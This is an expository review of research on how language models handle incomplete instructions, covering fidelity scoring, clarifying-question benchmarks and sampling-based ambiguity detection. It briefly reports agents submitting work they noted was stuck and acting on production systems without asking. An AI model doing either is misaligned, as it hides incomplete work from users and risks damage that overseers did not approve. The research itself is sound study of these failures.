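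Another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. It then scored every dimension twice, once for whether the slot was filled and once for whether the content matched the complete prompt. Each of these scores could be 0, 0.5 or 1. The fidelity score is the weighted sum

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₈f₈

where fᵢ is the content score for a dimension, wᵢ is its importance to the task, and the weights add up to 1. Replacing the content scores with the slot scores gives the corresponding measure of structure. If all eight slots are filled, the weights are equal, and two slots hold the wrong content, structure is 1 but fidelity is 0.75.

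Of the 1,440 Chinese outputs, 25.7% received the top overall score despite fidelity below 0.8, as did 58.6% of the 634 English outputs with complete scores. One business analysis received the top overall score but lacked the two analytical methods that the complete prompt called for. These percentages don't estimate how often drift occurs in ordinary use, because seven of every eight prompts were deliberately incomplete. The "intent" was also a prompt written for the experiment, not a real user's wish.

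Two people then scored a sample of 60 outputs. The table compares their average overall scores with the model's.

| Type of output | Number | Human raters | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top overall score, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 3.12 | 5.00 |
| Top overall score, fidelity 0.9 or above | 15 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| Written from the complete prompt | 10 | 3.90 | 4.90 |
| Overall score of 3 or below | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

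Peng emphasises the gap of almost two points in the first row. But the human raters were also about a point stricter on high-fidelity outputs and on those written from complete prompts, so the difference associated with low fidelity is closer to 0.8 points (3.12 versus 3.90). That is still noticeable, though the sample is small.

The more specific questions seem to have produced more consistent answers. Human and model scores correlated at 0.70 for fidelity, compared with 0.25 for the overall score. The two human raters showed moderate agreement on fidelity but agreed on the overall score hardly more often than chance would predict. Both raters were research collaborators, and one already knew the framework. Peng created the framework and co-founded a company that sells related tools.

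Partial credit can overstate how well a guess matches what the user wanted. In travel tasks from which Peng had removed the location, fidelity stayed at 0.7 or higher in 85% of cases, but two other models, given only the task's title and subject, rated the location as predictable in only 10% of those tasks. Peng's explanation is that almost any plausible default earns a partial match, though a user who wanted to stay in Brooklyn might not consider an itinerary for Manhattan half right.

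### Clear requirements that nobody requested

Scoring fidelity separately also helps when a model writes requirements from customers' comments. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 90 mobile app reviews and asked for a specification based on them, trying five ways of prompting each model. An evaluator scored the results from 1 to 5 on structure, completeness, fidelity, conciseness and clarity. The fidelity score depended on how many requirements the model had made up.

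Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored 3 on fidelity with every type of prompt, and mostly 4 but sometimes 5 on clarity. The researchers found that the models occasionally added plausible requirements that had no basis in the reviews. Phi-3 Mini showed the opposite pattern, scoring 4 on fidelity for most prompts but only 2 or 3 on clarity.

Averaging the five criteria hides this difference. Llama 3 and Mistral, with their best prompts, had the highest averages, 3.6 each, and a 5 for clarity raised both considerably. Phi-3 Mini invented less but averaged between 3.0 and 3.4. Someone choosing a model by its average score would therefore have chosen one that made up more requirements. These were small, older models scored by one person, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, though the problem with averaging doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

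### Counting what is covered and what is unwanted

Two simple measures separate what a specification leaves out from what it wrongly includes:

coverage = true requirements covered / all true requirements

unwanted share = unwanted lines / all lines

Suppose the shop's retry module has five true requirements. The customer must pay exactly once, the module must retry payments that really failed, it must stop after a set number of attempts, the customer must learn the outcome, and the shop must keep a record of each attempt. The model writes a 12-line specification. Four lines cover the last four requirements, and six settle harmless details such as the delay between attempts and the log format. The other two are unwanted. One requires the module to store customers' card details, and the other requires it to resend every timed-out payment without checking whether it went through.

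Coverage is 4/5, or 80%, and the unwanted share is 2/12, or about 17%. Counting the six harmless lines as drift would raise that share to 67%. The line about resending payments affects both measures, as distortions often do, because it is unwanted and also means that the specification fails to ensure a single payment.

Neither figure shows how serious the mistakes are. The one missing requirement is the most important of the five. If it carries half the total weight and the other four carry an eighth each, weighted coverage is only 50%. The unwanted share also falls when harmless lines are added. Twelve more would cut it from 17% to 8% while leaving both bad lines in place and giving the owner twice as much to read. The number of unwanted lines is therefore worth reporting as well as their share.

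Published studies use similar measures but define them differently. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a model captured 43 of 71 reference requirements (60.6%). Of the requirements it generated, 81.8% at least partly matched the reference list. The other 18.2% matched nothing on the list, but that doesn't mean nobody wanted them. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) reports that 7 of 114 requirements generated from existing code (6.1%) described things the code didn't do. The rate was 1.8% in one project and 10.3% in the other. These requirements describe the program incorrectly, but they aren't necessarily unwanted.

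Measured coverage of requirements depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) uses an automatic measure of similarity to compare requirements written by models and students with a validated list. With the threshold at 0.8, Claude 3 Sonnet covered 96% of the list and the students 53%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduced the model's coverage to 89% and the students' to 15%. The students' work hadn't changed, so at least one of their two figures is a poor guide to what they had understood. The paper also cautions that high coverage of a fixed list doesn't show whether a model can find other requirements that customers would expect.

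An owner who has typed one sentence doesn't have a validated list of essential points. The owner could write down those points before opening the draft and compare the two, so that the model's wording doesn't influence the list, but the list would still omit anything the owner doesn't know. Measuring the share of unwanted lines doesn't require a list, but somebody has to decide which lines are unwanted. If the owner decides while reading the draft, they can still approve a plausible line simply because it is there.

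## Asking questions before writing

If the model asks questions before it writes, the user has to say what they want, because there is no draft to agree with. Questions can also bring out facts and preferences that appear nowhere in the project's files. But they help only if the model detects that information is missing, asks about the right thing and uses the reply.

### Interviews between people

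Requirements engineers have run many experiments on elicitation, the work of drawing requirements out of people. Besides interviewing people, an analyst can have them sort cards into groups, think aloud during a task, or help build a hierarchy of concepts step by step (laddering). *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed these experiments and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not appear to matter.

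In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies and reached the same conclusion about interviews, although laddering and card sorting were sometimes more efficient. But the evidence is thin. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because hardly anyone had repeated the experiments. In the update, few studies reported enough data to combine statistically, so the reviewers had to count the studies for and against each finding. The update also overturned one earlier finding about session length.

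Interviewers also miss many ambiguities during the conversation. For *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues had 42 students play analysts and customers who wanted a phone app. After each interview, the analyst and a second student listened to the recording and noted every remark that seemed ambiguous. Of all the ambiguities found, the analysts had noticed 32% during the interview, and the other 68% were found only in the review. The analyst and the second listener tended to find different ones.

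The participants were students, and many of the seemingly ambiguous remarks they counted may have been harmless. The experiment ended with the review, so it doesn't show how much the extra questions would have revealed. Still, it suggests that a second look is worthwhile before anyone writes the specification. Because of semantic collapse, a model may gain little from rereading an instruction. It may be more useful to have a second reader, or to compare several programs written from the same instruction and ask about their differences.

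### When a question is worth asking

A model that asked about every detail would be slower than doing the work by hand. Let p be the probability that the model's reading is wrong, C the cost of redoing the work if it is, and q the cost of asking. A question is worthwhile when

p × C > q

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the model has misread the shop owner's "pay again". Redoing the retry module would take 60 minutes, and the question would take 5 minutes of the owner's time. Going ahead without asking would lead to an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework, which is more than 5, so the model should ask. With these times, a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 5/60, or about 8%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) places such decisions within the theory of the value of information, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s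 and weighs the effort of finding something out against the benefit of acting with less uncertainty.

But the model has to use its own estimate of p. An overconfident model might put it at 0.05 and so expect only 3 minutes of rework. That is less than the 5 minutes a question would take, so the model proceeds without asking. The actual expected rework is still 18 minutes, 13 more than asking would take.

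Overestimating the probability wastes less time in this example. If the true probability is 0.05 and the model estimates it at 0.3, the model asks a question that takes 5 minutes of the owner's time and saves 3 on average. But a model that did this for 40 details of a specification would waste 80 minutes.

In the extreme case, the model does not notice that it has misread the instruction, so it estimates p as zero and will not ask, however large C is.

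The rule also assumes that the answer settles the matter. If it does so only with probability r, the condition becomes p × r × C > q. In the example, r has to be above 5/18, or about 0.28. A vague question may fall below that, and so may a clear question to someone who doesn't know the answer. If the model can settle the point by reading a log, it should do that first, because that requires nothing of the owner.

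### Noticing that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents can tell a complete request from an incomplete one. They took 500 real GitHub issues, each with tests for a correct fix, and had GPT-4o write shorter versions that left out much of the detail. Agents received one version or the other at random, with instructions either that they could ask questions or that asking was critical to success.

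The table shows how often each model failed to ask about an incomplete issue ("missed") and how often it asked about a complete one ("needless").

| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
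| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the prompt urged it to ask questions. Llama began asking about almost everything, Deepseek asked less, and Qwen never asked at all. Telling a model to ask more questions therefore often changes how readily it asks, without making it better at recognizing which requests need them. The shortened issues were vaguer than most incomplete issues people write, so the gaps should have been fairly easy to notice.

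In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, which a simulated user with the full issue answered. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete issues, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Some of these models could evidently get useful information by asking, but they often didn't ask unless they had to.

Newer models have the same problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Human annotators put three to five "blockers" into each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction that the agent cannot resolve by searching or guessing. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague,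 who answers questions about blockers and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

The first two columns of numbers show the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. "Blockers found" is the share of blockers the model asked about, and "relevant questions" is the share of its questions that were about a blocker.

| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers found | Relevant questions |
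| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
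| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Part of the drop comes from the design, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. But no model found more than about 36% of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models' extensive knowledge of ordinary engineering practice leads them to use common patterns, even when those are wrong for the task.

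When the GPT models failed, they had mostly worked from wrong beliefs and seldom detected that anything was missing, which amounts to underestimating p. Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected the problem but did nothing about it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A better estimate of p would not have been enough to prevent these failures.

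Training can improve both skills. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about an unresolved blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Leaving that final reward aside, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the scheme implies a rule for when to ask. The trained model found more blockers and asked fewer irrelevant questions. Training on SQL tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

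### Gaps that are easy to ask about

Whether an agent asks also depends on what is missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 69 kinds of task in releasing and running software (DevOps), such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, 2,208 in total, without changing the task's correct action. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers tested five combinations of a model and an agent program, all running without human approval.

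Agents asked more often at each step as the target became less certain, but not at every step as the intent became less clear. In the second case, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions in Claude Code rose from 30.2% to 33.9% and then 63.1%, but fell to 49.6% for the vaguest instructions.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to how easily an agent can frame the question. If the user says "delete the old branch" and the project has three old branches, the agent can list them and ask which one the user means. When the intent is vague, the agent has no such list to draw a question from, so it guesses or stops without a clear question. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because the instructions with vaguer intent also contained more signs of a live production system.

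If the explanation is right, agents may not ask about the most important gaps in short instructions, which often concern what the user is trying to achieve. An agent working on the shop's code would readily ask which of two payment modules to change, but might not ask what should happen when a payment succeeds and the response is lost.

Agents still asked far too little about targets. When they acted, the action was correct and suitably limited in 67.9% of runs where the instruction fully identified the target, but in only 8.6% where the target was least certain. They also seemed to take little account of possible damage, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it could have affected a shared or production system. Under the rule for when to ask, greater damage means a higher C, which should make a question worthwhile even at a low p.

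How often a model asks questions before writing depends on both the model and the program it runs in. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs in each of two programs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but in 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it.

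### Asking well and using the answer

Other benchmarks instruct the agent to ask questions and test how well it asks them. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One lacked the goal, one lacked technical conditions, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user then answered questions from eleven coding agents.

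The best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing conditions and needed an average of 1.5 exchanges for each one. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only later ask about the sorting order. The average counts only the conditions an agent recovered, so an agent that stops asking early can look efficient. CodeLlama averaged 1.6 exchanges but recovered only 39%.

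Vague terms caused the most trouble. People can usually see that "reasonable time" is vague, as the cancelled Dutch project showed, but agents were better at noticing missing details than vague words such as "fast".

Asking several questions in one message saves time, but *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in simulated apps, found that agents that did this sometimes lost track of which answer belonged to which question. Other agents asked questions too vague for the user to help, or received a good answer and then broke a requirement from the original instruction. Numbering the questions might prevent the mix-ups between answers.

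*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to commercial work, with 100 tasks derived from jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, looks through the project's materials and can question a simulated client with no set limit. It then builds the software without further contact. A task succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

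The researchers gave two models the same tasks under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 6% of tasks without questions, 49% with questions and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded in 5%, 39% and 71%. Questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between the first and last conditions for Luna, and about half of it for Flash. Of the nine models tested with questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%.

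The main loss came from questions the agents never asked. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents decided when to stop, so either they stopped too early or they didn't know what else to ask. They still passed many tests for requirements the client had not fully disclosed, presumably because they could infer some of those requirements from the materials.

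Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had understood what the client had told them. After the conversation, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about the requirements. For requirements that the client had fully disclosed, 2.8% to 6.4% of the answers were wrong and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete. An agent could also answer correctly and still write incorrect code. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed data but accept an empty history. But its code first converted all input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history.

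### When an answer still helps

A late answer is worth less because the agent has already acted on its guess. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit. If V₀ is the value of an answer at the start and c is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, then

value of the answer now ≤ V₀ × (1 − c)

An unclear goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so c should rise quickly. A missing input, such as which file to read, affects only some steps.

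To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. The agents could not ask questions, so differences in what they asked did not affect the results. The clearest results came from short tasks in which agents used online tools. The figures below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

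| When the answer arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Knowing the goal from the start added 0.40 to the success rate, while getting an answer about it after 30% of the work added only 0.10. Answers about inputs still helped slightly until about halfway through the work.

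The groups were small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. In code-repair tasks, an answer about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it came after 90% of the work. According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the results only weakly support this. The safer conclusion is that questions about the goal should come first.

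Agents ask later than that when they can choose the timing. In 300 such sessions, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, with the first coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with the first coming on average 50% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can also ask too early. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an SQL task but no access to the database or related material, the share of blockers it found fell from 61% to 11%. It could not ask about a confusing column it had not seen. In the Ambig-SWE tests, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, used roughly six questions, and obtained only slightly more information. Some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code.

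It therefore seems best to look first, then ask, then write. The Upwork tasks support separating asking from writing. When the researchers let agents keep asking questions while coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. Real clients also tend to reveal requirements early. In the conversations behind these tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of each conversation.

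### The burden on the user

It is easy to underestimate q. A question takes time to answer and interrupts the user, and users may stop paying attention if there are too many. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, but Anthropic describes the problem as approval fatigue. A user who answers "yes" out of habit gives the model no information and makes its interpretation look confirmed.

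HiL-Bench penalizes irrelevant questions by scoring agents on the harmonic mean of the share of blockers they find and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / (0.8 + 0.08), or about 15%. The score doesn't account for how much work each question takes to answer, although choosing between two options is much easier for a user than explaining a refund policy.

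### Simulated users

Almost all the results on agents come from simulated users, who don't get tired and usually know the answer. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client had the complete requirements, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it, which wouldn't happen with a real client. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and more than half of those 561 were wrong as first written. The simulated user in AppWorld-UL was more reliable, with 4 wrong replies out of 312, but that reliability also makes it less like a person. Dieste and colleagues note that users often can't describe their own tasks, leave important things out, or are unwilling to cooperate.

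In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early, and rarely expressed real uncertainty. The researchers call this an "easy mode" because it made agents succeed more often than they did with people. The people were playing customers from written instructions, so simulated users may differ even more from customers with problems of their own.

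Simulated users can bias results for or against the agent. In tests with participants from four countries, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench may also be less helpful than a person, who might respond to a poor question by explaining what the agent should have asked. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence that agents fail to ask questions than of how much a real user's answers would improve the work.

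### Questions the user cannot answer

Asking questions can't recover information the user doesn't have. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE could say "I don't have that information", and Deepseek-v2 wasted several questions on technical details that someone reporting a problem would be unlikely to know. A mistaken user is harder to deal with than one who admits ignorance. The shop owner, for example, would confirm the request to pay again, making the model more confident in the wrong reading.

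## Detecting divergence automatically

An agent can ask only about the gaps it detects in an instruction, and agents often detect few. Having a model carry out the same instruction several times and comparing the results can reveal others. If one program sorts a list in ascending order and another in descending order, the instruction probably didn't specify the order, even if the model never flagged the omission.

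### Comparing several attempts

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, use this procedure:

1. The model writes some test inputs for the task, including unusual ones. A simple program then makes many more by altering them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the same instruction, with some randomness so that they can differ.
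3. The computer runs every program on every input.
4. Programs that give the same outputs throughout go into one group.

If there is only one group, ClarifyGPT treats the instruction as clear and returns one of the programs. If there is more than one, it treats the instruction as ambiguous.

Grouping programs by behaviour ignores differences in how they are written, but the groups depend on which inputs are tested. For example, programs for the two readings of Lahiri's instruction to remove duplicates return different results for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, but both return the list 1, 2, 3 unchanged.

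Disagreement is informative because two programs that give different outputs for the same input can't both be what the user wants, unless the user doesn't mind which output they get. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a lower limit on the error rate. Let E be the chance that a program gives the wrong output for a typical input, and D the chance that two programs disagree on one. They can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so

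D ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree 30% of the time, their average error rate must be at least 15%. With 10 programs per task, the method detected about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, but they assume that each description has exactly one correct program. The shop owner may be equally happy with two different error messages, and then the disagreement is harmless.

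The inequality gives no upper limit on E. Programs that never disagree can all be wrong.

### Turning differences into questions

When ClarifyGPT finds several groups, it takes one program from each and asks the model to work out which part of the instruction led to the difference. The model then writes questions about that part, and ClarifyGPT adds the user's answers to the instruction before the model writes the final program.

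One of the test tasks was to "write a function to sort a list of elements". ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, a tool that questions the user about every request, asked five questions. One was which programming language to use, although the request already contained a line of Python.

Mu and colleagues tried ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on 427 short Python exercises. It flagged 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered them, and the share of exercises for which GPT-4 wrote a correct program rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The participants could look up the intended behaviour in each exercise's tests, which included the expected outputs, but someone with a new idea for a program has no such tests to consult.

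Differences between programs can also come from coding mistakes, in which case asking the user about the instruction wastes their time. The method is hard to apply to programs that take images or files as input, or that return no output to compare. A payment module relies on another company's system for much of what it does, so testing it this way would require simulating that system.

### Turning differences into a clearer text

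*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites the instruction without asking anyone. It relies on input-output examples already in the instruction.

The tool samples 20 programs, groups them, and measures how widely they are spread using semantic entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. If all the programs behave alike, H is 0. With natural logarithms, a 90–10 split gives about 0.33 and an even split about 0.69. SpecFix also measures how many of the examples the programs satisfy.

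SpecFix then chooses which behaviour the text should describe. If any groups satisfy all the examples, it picks the largest of them. If none do, it has the model repair a program from the largest group until the program fits the examples. Next, it shows the model the chosen program and the rejected ones, and asks for a small change to the text that allows the chosen program and rules out the others. It then samples new programs to check whether the change worked.

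In one task, the instruction was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of the programs did both in sequence, as the example required. The other 90% swapped the case of only the consonants. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong reading, but SpecFix used the example to pick the smaller group. After it added "Additionally" to the instruction, every program was correct.

Across two benchmarks and three models, SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions. The rate of correct programs rose by about a third for those descriptions and by 4.3 percentage points overall. In one run with GPT-4o, SpecFix changed about 120 descriptions on one benchmark. The success rate rose for 28 of them but fell for 16.

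Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. In a separate test with GPT-4o, reducing disagreement alone improved the success rate by 0.9%, matching the examples alone improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. Without examples, the tool can only rewrite the text to fit the model's most common reading. If that reading is wrong, the new text will state the mistake more clearly, and later checks based on disagreement will be less likely to find it.

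### When every attempt agrees

The main objection to these methods is semantic collapse, in which every program the model writes follows the same reading of an instruction that allows several. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls the collapse benign if that reading is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't. The user can't tell from the programs' behaviour which kind of collapse has happened.

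One of their examples asks for the maximum value in a list that contains different types of items. Suppose the list contains 3, 7.5, 5 and the word "pear". The largest number is 7.5, the largest whole number is 5, and the item that comes last alphabetically is "pear". The instruction doesn't specify which of these counts as the maximum. In every attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Since the programs all gave the same result, nothing would have prompted ClarifyGPT to ask a question.

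Many people would probably want 7.5, so the model's reading is a sensible default. The test still shows the problem, because a user who wanted 5 would see no sign that the instruction could be read another way.

To measure how often this happens, Richter and Papadakis sample programs one at a time and compare each new program with the first on all the test inputs. As soon as one behaves differently, they stop sampling and record that the model has not collapsed on that task. If the budget runs out and all the programs have behaved the same, they record a collapse. Stopping early saves money on tasks where the model soon produces a program that behaves differently.

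They applied this to MBPP, a set of 378 short Python exercises, using versions that earlier researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The table shows the percentage of exercises for which all the sampled programs behaved alike.

| Model | Ambiguous, 10 samples | Ambiguous, 25 samples | Incomplete, 10 samples | Incomplete, 25 samples | Contradictory, 10 samples | Contradictory, 25 samples |
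| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8 | 52.6 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 48.4 | 57.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0 | 23.8 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 57.4 | 50.0 |

With 10 samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of these exercises therefore produced no disagreement, even though each contained a deliberate flaw. The method works to some extent because disagreement became more common on average when the instructions were worse, but it gives no warning on many individual tasks.

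Some of these collapses were benign. GPT-4.1-mini's programs all agreed on 50.3% of the ambiguous exercises. On 23.0% of the ambiguous exercises, they agreed but were all wrong, which is a detrimental collapse. So when the programs all agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. Across the three models and three kinds of flaw, detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the exercises, compared with at least 10% for the original wording.

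Some detrimental collapses have causes other than misreading. On hard problems, a model may understand the task but make the same coding mistake each time. The rate was also high, at 18% to 32%, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems, and making those instructions vaguer hardly changed it. The models tested are no longer current and the exercises are small, so the percentages may not carry over to a specification for a whole product.

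### How many samples are enough

Sampling more programs makes it more likely that a rare reading will appear. Suppose the model follows some other reading in a share ε of its attempts. The chance that k independent attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, one needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Valentin and colleagues derived this bound for disagreement between programs, and Richter and Papadakis apply it to collapse. It is the same calculation that gave 29 outputs for spotting a missing requirement by reading.

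For 95% confidence that other readings make up no more than 10% of what the model would write (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), 29 programs have to agree, since log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4. If only ten programs are sampled and all agree, solving (1 − ε)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives ε ≈ 0.26, so at the same confidence, the model could still follow another reading in about a quarter of its attempts.

Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for 10 programs per exercise.

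Even if all 10 or 29 programs agree, their shared reading may be wrong, because the bound covers only what the same model would write next. A model that always takes "pay again" to mean resending the payment would still produce matching programs after 29,000 attempts. The bound also covers only differences that the test inputs can reveal. To expose the double charge, an input would have to simulate a payment that went through but whose response was lost. A model that treats a timeout as a failed payment is unlikely to write such an input.

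Making the samples more random helps a little and costs nothing extra. On the original MBPP exercises, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 25 at the usual temperature reduced it from 11.1% to 8.5%, but cost two and a half times as much.

### Questions about the wrong difference

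Even when a model's sampled programs disagree, it may still ask about the wrong thing. Richter and Papadakis ran ClarifyGPT's conversations using GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who knew the intended behaviour. The model sampled new programs after each answer and kept asking questions until all the programs agreed.

On the ambiguous exercises, this raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, but the same model scored about 76% with the original wording. The remaining 48.7% of conversations ended with all the programs giving the same wrong answer. In nearly half of those, the model never asked a question.

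In the others, the questions didn't address the main problem. ClarifyGPT builds its questions from differences between the programs it samples. If two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. The answer makes the programs agree, but both still contain the more basic mistake.

### Starting from possible answers

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates questions first and then tests whether the answers would change the program, whereas ClarifyGPT generates programs first and bases its questions on the differences between them.

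The model lists as many questions about the instruction as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that don't concern required behaviour. It also discards those that the instruction already answers, but must cite the words that answer them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it, so that one coding error isn't mistaken for a difference in meaning. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

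For the mixed list above, one question could be whether decimals count. Programs that count them return 7.5 and programs that ignore them return 5, so CONTRA would keep the question. It would drop a question about whether to use a loop, because the outputs would be the same. This method partly avoids semantic collapse because the model has to write programs for a reading it would never have chosen by itself, but the model still has to generate the question first.

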